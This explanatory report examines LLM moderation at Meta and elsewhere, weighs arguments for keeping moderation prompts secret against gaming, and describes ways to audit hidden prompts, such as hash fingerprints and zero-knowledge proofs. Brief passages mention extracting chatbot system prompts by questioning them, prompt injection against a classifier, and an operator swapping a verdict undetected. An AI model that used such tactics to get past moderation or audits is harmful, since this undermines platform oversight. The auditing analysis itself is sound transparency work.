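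The model did much better in the earlier tests, where it cleared 85–99% of the permitted comments in balanced sets at about the same recall. In the live queue, roughly 2,430 of the 2,700 items were harmless, and the model would have cleared about 1,100 of them, or 46%. The cruder prompt and the harder mix of content probably both contributed to the drop. A platform that had published only the earlier results would have given a misleading idea of the model's performance on the live queue, even though every number was accurate. The model would also have cleared about 13 of the roughly 270 real violations, removing them from the queue without human review.

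In another part of the trial, the model highlighted words that might break a rule, and people made the decision. Reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in speed. This part compared two weeks with highlights to the two weeks before, and the reviewers had volunteered, so practice or enthusiasm may explain some of the gain. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that highlighting could also nudge reviewers into agreeing with the model.

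They recommend that appeals against a model's decision never go back to the same model. EU law has a similar rule in Article 20, which requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from leaving those decisions to automation alone.

### Meta's figures

Meta said publicly in May 2025 that language models outperformed humans in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026 it announced that "more advanced AI systems" would take over much of its enforcement over the next few years, and that it would use fewer outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models.

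Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep people in charge of the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. It also published results from early tests:

- The systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
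- The systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- Views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

These are all company figures, and most lack the number needed to interpret them. Five thousand scam attempts may be a large or tiny share of what was getting through. Reports about celebrities may fall because there are fewer impersonators or because users have stopped reporting them. The result on sexual solicitation is the most informative because it includes both missed violations and mistakes, but it covers one narrow area that Meta chose to present.

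In a broader statement later in the year, Meta said that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). This is a much smaller improvement than the 60% in the March announcement, which suggests that the early examples were among the best.

A 13% cut in the error rate can still mean more wrongful removals. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are wrong. A system with a 13% lower error rate would get 8.7% of its removals wrong. If it is cheap enough to run on more content and removes 1,200 posts, about 104 of those removals are wrong. The quoted statement omits the underlying error rate, any breakdown by language and who decided what counted as a mistake.

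Reports also differ on how far the change has gone. Citing Axios, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI handled 50% of content review in June 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that AI replaced roughly half of human review requests in 2025 and that Meta plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. That would be a much smaller change than replacing 90% of review staff, as Hutchinson's title describes. None of these figures is a share of all enforcement decisions, many of which older classifiers made without human review.

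### What employees describe

Employees gave a quite different account, telling the Guardian in November 2026 that the change had been "a mess", according to Dupré. They said the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Some teams had half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. Earlier that year, heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* had reported similar complaints from employees about a rushed rollout in which models blocked or hid harmless posts.

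Employees see cases that never appear in a company's announcement, and similar complaints in separate reports deserve some weight. But these employees are anonymous and may fear for their jobs, and people who deal with failures all day see few successes. Their accounts are good evidence that certain kinds of mistakes happen, but can't establish how often.

The testimony and Meta's average could both be true. As an invented example, suppose human reviewers made 80 mistakes on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages, while the new system makes 56 and 31. Total mistakes fall by 13%, from 100 to 87, but mistakes on posts in other languages rise by 55%. Meta could settle the matter by publishing the real numbers. The Act already requires it to report accuracy for each official EU language, though this leaves out most of the languages its users speak. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform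 integrity in South Asia* focuses on the users left out, and argues that cuts to safety teams do the most harm in regions where Meta's moderation has failed before. In March, Meta presented language coverage as a strength of the new systems, which handle languages spoken by 98% of people online.

The underlying model has also changed. heise reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini, trained on past human decisions in appeals, and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Thomas and colleagues had warned that a prompt tuned for one model may work less well on another. Unless Meta reran its tests after the switch, its test results describe a system it no longer uses.

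### The Oversight Board's consultation

Neither side's evidence is an independent measurement. The Oversight Board is better placed than most outsiders to provide one because it has had confidential access to Meta's deployment, although Meta set up the Board and funds it. When Meta announced its plans in March, the Board welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, and less distressing work for reviewers. It also warned of risks, including bias, invented facts, and trouble with sarcasm and coded language. It called for independent oversight during the transition and enough data to judge performance.

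Its October 2026 consultation asks how LLM moderation compares with older classifiers and human review, when a case should go to a person, and how well the models handle images, video and languages with little training data. It also asks what users should be told and how they should be able to appeal. The resulting guidance is meant for the whole industry.

CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, responded with examples of hatred that moderation tends to miss. One is an Instagram video that celebrates the Holocaust with the caption "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model given only the caption would miss this. CyberWell also objects to lenient treatment of accounts with large followings, and wants platforms to check usernames and audio as well as posts.

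CyberWell mainly wants Meta to miss fewer violations, while the employees mostly complain that Meta took down harmless posts. Lowering the threshold for removal would catch more violations but also take down more harmless posts. Better use of context could reduce both errors. To test whether Meta's system achieves this, the Board could have people label a random sample of posts, including ones the system left up, and publish the share of violations missed and the share of permitted posts removed in each language.

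## Secrecy against gaming, and ways to check a prompt that stays secret

Meta could publish error rates for every language without revealing its prompts. Asking a platform to publish the prompts themselves is harder to justify, because people might use them to write posts that get past the classifier. X gives this reason for withholding Grox's prompts. In their position paper on moderation rules, Neumann and colleagues note that some volunteer moderators also worry about "easier circumvention". EU law does not require platforms to publish prompts, but Onyx Digital Intelligence points out that the law's public transparency duties contain no exemption based on the risk of gaming.

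### The argument for secrecy

The argument rests on three premises:

1. People who know the instructions will adapt their posts to them.
2. Their adaptation will make the classifier less accurate.
3. The lost accuracy will outweigh whatever outside scrutiny would gain.

People do try to adapt. After Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, a file in a companion repository revealed that the system gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the original author engaged with that reply. Bekavac and Mayer found that commentary on the 2025 update came largely from people writing informal posts to reverse-engineer the system or help others reach more readers. Bekavac and Mayer don't report whether the advice works, and it concerns ranking, not moderation.

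Keeping a prompt secret slows down people who want to game it but doesn't stop them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested email filters of the time. A spammer with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked messages through by adding up to 150 innocent words, while one who could send test messages needed only 30. Those filters weighed individual words, so the numbers don't apply to language models, but feedback probably still helps. Anyone can get feedback from a forum by posting something and seeing whether it stays up.

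Secret prompts also leak. For *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), Neumann, Pi and Singh collected 1,309 system prompts, most of them from five public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each collection had between 7,300 and 65,900 bookmarks in July 2025. Many of the prompts came from closed chatbots, whose instructions people can extract by questioning them. People can't question the model that moderates them, so its prompt should be harder to extract. But if the platform passes on the model's explanations, wording from the prompt may appear in them, as it did in Chance and Chang's experiment with reclaimed slurs.

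Whether adaptation harms the classifier depends on how easily people can fake the features it relies on. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, models an operator who publishes a rule and people who then change their features whenever the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. Ignoring this behaviour can make a classifier much less accurate. Under some assumptions about that effort or expense, a classifier designed to account for the behaviour can do nearly as well as any classifier could.

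Secrecy can even make matters worse. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), study people who have to guess a hidden rule and respond to their guess. They define

price of opacity = error with a hidden rule − error with a public rule

and give conditions under which it is above zero, so that publishing the rule is better for the operator too. Honest people can guess wrong. On the baking forum, a member who doesn't know that the rules allow one link to their own work may include two and lose the post. These are models with simple features and known costs, so they can't predict how publication would affect a particular prompt. They do show that a classifier doesn't always get worse when people know the rule.

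SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter, has remained useful even though its rules and their default scores have been public for more than twenty years. Mail administrators combine the rules with lists of known spam sources and a component that learns from their own mail, so a spammer who has read every rule still faces defences that differ from site to site. Nobody knows how well a secret version would have worked.

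X doesn't apply the argument consistently. It withholds the wording of the spam prompt but publishes the follower threshold and the account exemptions, which reveal where the check never runs. That may help a spammer more than the definition of spam would. X may consider the threshold safe to publish because spam under small accounts reaches few people, a reason the code calls "low_blast_radius".

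Knowing the prompt might also help someone write a prompt injection, but people can attempt one without knowing the prompt, so an operator needs a defence either way.

The third premise is a comparison, so testing it requires numbers. Suppose a platform gets a million posts a day, 1% of them spam, and publishing the prompt cuts the share of spam it catches from 90% to 85%, which lets through 500 more spam posts a day. Suppose also that readers find a badly worded sentence in the prompt, and fixing it lowers the false-positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point, which prevents 990 wrongful removals a day. Publication is then worthwhile if a wrongful removal does at least about half as much harm as a missed spam post. If detection dropped by much more, or the prompt had no such mistake, secrecy would be better. The platform is in the best position to estimate these quantities, but X's comment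 in the code doesn't give an estimate for any of them.

### Spam, hate speech and politics

The argument for secrecy is strongest for spam. A spammer can send thousands of variations from disposable accounts, keep using the ones that get through, and lose almost nothing on the rest. Changing the wording to avoid detection doesn't stop a message from being spam. Readers gain little from a detailed list of current spam signals, because almost everyone already understands what "no spam" means.

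Most people who might break a hate-speech rule have one account and care about keeping it. If they read the rule and leave out the slur, the rule has achieved its purpose. They can't comply with a definition they haven't seen, or argue on appeal that a moderator misread it. Facebook had published 41 detailed hate-speech guidelines by 2022 and continued to enforce them. Some people use such detail to stay just within the rules or to switch to coded language, like the juice-box emoji in CyberWell's example. But people also use coded language where the rules are vague, because they want to get past human readers as well.

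Platforms have a further reason to publish their rules about political content. A secret instruction to treat one party's slogans as spam would affect public debate, and the people it harmed would have no way to find it. But publishing the rules could also help organised influence campaigns, which probe a system much as spammers do.

A platform could publish the definitions and exceptions in its prompt, which tell people what they may post, and withhold the list of current scam phrases. The baking forum's sentence about members' own links belongs in the public part. A sentence telling the model to watch for a particular fake shop can stay secret, at least until the shop disappears.

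### What users want to know

Neumann, Pi and Singh also surveyed 109 people about chatbot system prompts, after showing them real examples. Of these people, 68% definitely wanted some transparency, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% wanted none. The study's headline figure of 89% is the sum of the first two groups.

Many respondents also accepted general arguments against publication, with 73% calling security risks a valid argument, 57% misuse and 40% political weaponisation. They cared least about the company's legal liability and its brand. Many users would therefore accept gaming as a reason for secrecy, but fewer would accept a platform's commercial interests.

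People also differed over what they wanted to see. The full prompt was the most popular choice, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. About 60% wanted the information when they first used a system, and 55% when the system changed. Some said they became curious about the prompt when the AI refused an innocent request, which is about the closest situation in the survey to having a post removed.

The survey didn't ask about moderation, and 44% of the respondents used AI at least daily, so the percentages may not describe users of a social network. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to say yes. Still, a plain summary of the spam policy and a notice whenever it changes would meet many of these requests without helping spammers much. Users would need some assurance that the summary matches the prompt, which auditors could provide.

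### Confidential reading and test interfaces

Five methods let an outsider check something about a prompt while the public never sees it.

| Method | What the auditor receives | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reading | The prompt, under a duty of secrecy | Does it contain a rule missing from the public policy? |
| Test interface | Labels or scores for posts the auditor submits | How often does the real classifier make mistakes, and for whom? |
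| Change log | The date of each edit, perhaps with a summary | Did labels change after the prompt did? |
| Fingerprint | A short code computed from the prompt | Is this the same text the platform committed to last March? |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof about one label or one audit result | Did the committed model and prompt produce it? |

The simplest check is to let an auditor read the prompt in confidence. An auditor with the baking forum's prompt would find the sentence about the rival forum in a minute, while a test of 1,000 random posts would miss it more than a third of the time. Reading the prompt doesn't show how the model applies it, so the auditor also needs the model's labels.

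Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) argue in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that outside auditors are rarely practical, because an auditor has to see trade secrets, have rare expertise and keep everything secure, and often nobody is acceptable to both the company and its users. These are serious problems for training data and model weights, but smaller ones for a policy of a few hundred words. They also note that the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company costs $13 million, so large companies evidently open confidential records to outsiders when they have to.

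There are few precedents for checking a secret prompt. The Oversight Board has looked at Meta's system confidentially but has not published an audit of the prompts. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits. Researchers had read source code in only one of them, a study of mobile news apps.

Twitter once planned to test a more restricted form of access. *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*, by the non-profit OpenMined, describes tools that let outside researchers study data and models without receiving either. The researcher sends in an analysis and gets back only the result. This suits questions about error rates better than questions about a prompt's wording, because someone has to read the prompt to answer those.

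A test interface would let auditors repeat the experiments from the earlier sections on the classifier a platform uses. They could swap the name of a group, reword a post, or submit one sentence fifty times under the production prompt and threshold. The interface would also have to accept the account details the live system receives, or the test inputs would differ from the real ones. An especially useful version would run each post twice, once under the secret prompt and once under the published policy alone. After allowing for variation between runs, auditors could compare the labels to find where the secret text matters.

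A few thousand test posts would need little computing power compared with a platform's daily traffic. The bigger concern is misuse. In Lowd and Meek's study, test queries let a spammer succeed with 30 words instead of 150. A platform could limit that risk by admitting only vetted auditors, capping their queries and delaying the results. Auditors would need to include canaries in case the interface gives them special treatment.

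No large platform appears to let outsiders query its LLM classifier with the production prompt in place. Perspective offered the public something close to this, but without the publishers' thresholds. Reddit lets volunteer moderators preview their own rules.

### Change logs and fingerprints

Keeping a dated log of prompt changes takes almost no extra work, because any competent team already saves old versions. The log is useful even if it leaves out the text of the prompts. If a forum's share of flagged posts jumps from 2% to 10% overnight, an auditor could check whether the prompt changed that day, and look for another cause if it didn't.

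Some chatbot companies publish logs that include the text of their prompts. According to Neumann, Pi and Singh, Anthropic's published prompts for Claude went within months from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic versions of it. Grok's published history shows that on 9 July 2025 xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a similar line, and on 15 July it told Grok to base answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. A reader who saw only the 15 July prompt would not know about these changes. But a log maintained by hand can omit versions that were in use, and Willison suspected that Grok's did.

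A platform that won't show the text can publish a fingerprint of it. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and there is no practical way to find a second text with the same one. To prevent people from guessing the prompt and checking their guess, the platform adds a long random string before computing the code:

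fingerprint = hash(random string + prompt)

Suppose the baking forum publishes a dated fingerprint each time it edits its prompt, and includes the current one in every statement of reasons. A year later, the baker takes the removal to an independent reviewer. The forum gives the reviewer the prompt and the random string, and the reviewer recomputes the fingerprint. A match with the one in the baker's statement shows that this is the text the forum committed to at the time. If the forum has since deleted an embarrassing sentence, the fingerprints will differ.

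Computing the fingerprint takes a fraction of a second, and spammers learn nothing from it except when the prompt was edited. Its serious weakness is that the forum could publish the fingerprint of a respectable prompt and use a different prompt to label posts. Stronger evidence has to connect the fingerprint to the labels.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2023), who proposed such proofs for Twitter's feed in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*, have elsewhere used sudoku to explain the idea. Someone can prove that they have solved a puzzle without showing a single number they filled in. For a moderation classifier, the statement would be

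there is a secret w such that fingerprint(w) = C and F(post, w) = label

Here w contains the model's weights and the prompt, C is the platform's published fingerprint, and F is the model's calculation. The auditor receives C, the post, the label and the proof. A platform that used a different prompt couldn't produce a valid proof for C.

Under the Twitter proposal, the company would publish a fingerprint of its ranking model. A user who suspected that Twitter was suppressing a post could request proofs of that post's score and of the scores of posts in their timeline, then compare the scores. The proofs would cover only the ranking model, so a post could have a valid proof of its score and still be missing because a filter had removed it before it reached the model.

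Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), in *ZKML*, measured how long such proofs take for a version of Twitter's ranking model with 48 million parameters. Proving one run took 358.7 seconds on a cloud machine with 32 processor threads, and checking the proof took 22 milliseconds. X's older system gathered about 1,700 candidate posts for a timeline. If each run scores one post, proving the whole set would take that machine about a week, so only spot checks were realistic. Proving a run of a small language model, a cut-down GPT-2, took about an hour on a much larger machine.

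Waiwitlikhit and colleagues went further and proved the results of whole audits. Their "censorship audit" tests whether a recommendation system ranks an item lower than its model implies, by comparing the item with a random sample of others. The sample sizes follow from a standard bound:

items needed = ln(20) ÷ (2 × margin²)

A margin of 5 percentage points requires 600 items, and the audit cost $0.42. A margin of 1 point requires 14,979 items, and that audit cost $10.59. An audit that compared demographic groups in a set of about 1,000 images cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, tested how recommendations would change under different conditions, which required proving the model's training twice. These systems were small, and the recommender was trained on film ratings from only 6,040 people. The method also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights.

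Language models are much larger, but the time needed to prove their output has fallen quickly. *ZKTorch* (2025) estimates that general-purpose methods could need hundreds of hours to prove a single output of Llama 2 7B. A specialised system called zkLLM took 388 seconds, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper's own method reduces the check from 2.4 seconds to 12 milliseconds by examining only a sampled path through the model, but the proof includes some of the model's weights, so it suits a provider with less need for secrecy.

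*Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter and token. zkLLM needs 30.2 trillionths of a second, and a newer system, FlashProve, needs 0.56 while still hiding the model. For a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token and a prompt and post totaling 1,000 tokens, a proof would take roughly ten minutes with zkLLM and 11 seconds with FlashProve. The two figures come from different hardware and models, so this is only a rough guide. Even 11 seconds is too slow for every post on a large platform, but it is fast enough for posts whose authors appeal.

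Both systems prove a simplified version of the calculation that uses whole numbers, whereas platforms run models with rounded decimals. The two versions can give different results when the choice between tokens is very close. In moderation, these close choices would often occur on borderline posts, which people are most likely to dispute.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the calculation that actually ran. The fingerprint covers the hidden prompt as well as the weights, so a provider that used a different system prompt would fail the check. In the published test, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics card. Song says part of the argument that this fast version preserves secrecy is still unresolved.

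The guarantee fits chatbots better than classifiers. With the default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the generated tokens and still pass. Song's main concern is a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, which would change far more of the tokens. But if a moderation model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token verdict, the verdict is less than 0.5% of the output. The platform could change "permitted" to "violating" and the proof might well still pass. Stricter settings would help only partly, because cutting the tolerance from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. A model that outputs only the one-token verdict would avoid the problem.

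Trusted hardware is an alternative that takes fewer resources. A chip signs a statement of which software and data it loaded, so the auditor has to trust the chip's maker instead of the platform. Song objects that the approach also depends on the chip's firmware and ties a provider to particular graphics cards, but an auditor who mainly distrusts the platform might accept these drawbacks.

Almost nobody has used such proofs on a public site. Giza, one company that has, describes a system that proves which algorithm produced a news site's recommendations and lets readers check the proofs in their browsers. That algorithm is open source, so the proofs only save readers from having to run it themselves.

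A proof also can't establish that a rule is fair. If the baking forum's committed prompt tells the model to flag every link to its rival, the proof that this prompt produced the label is still valid. To check the rule itself, an auditor could read the prompt once in confidence and record its fingerprint. Later proofs would then show that the forum is still using the text the auditor read.
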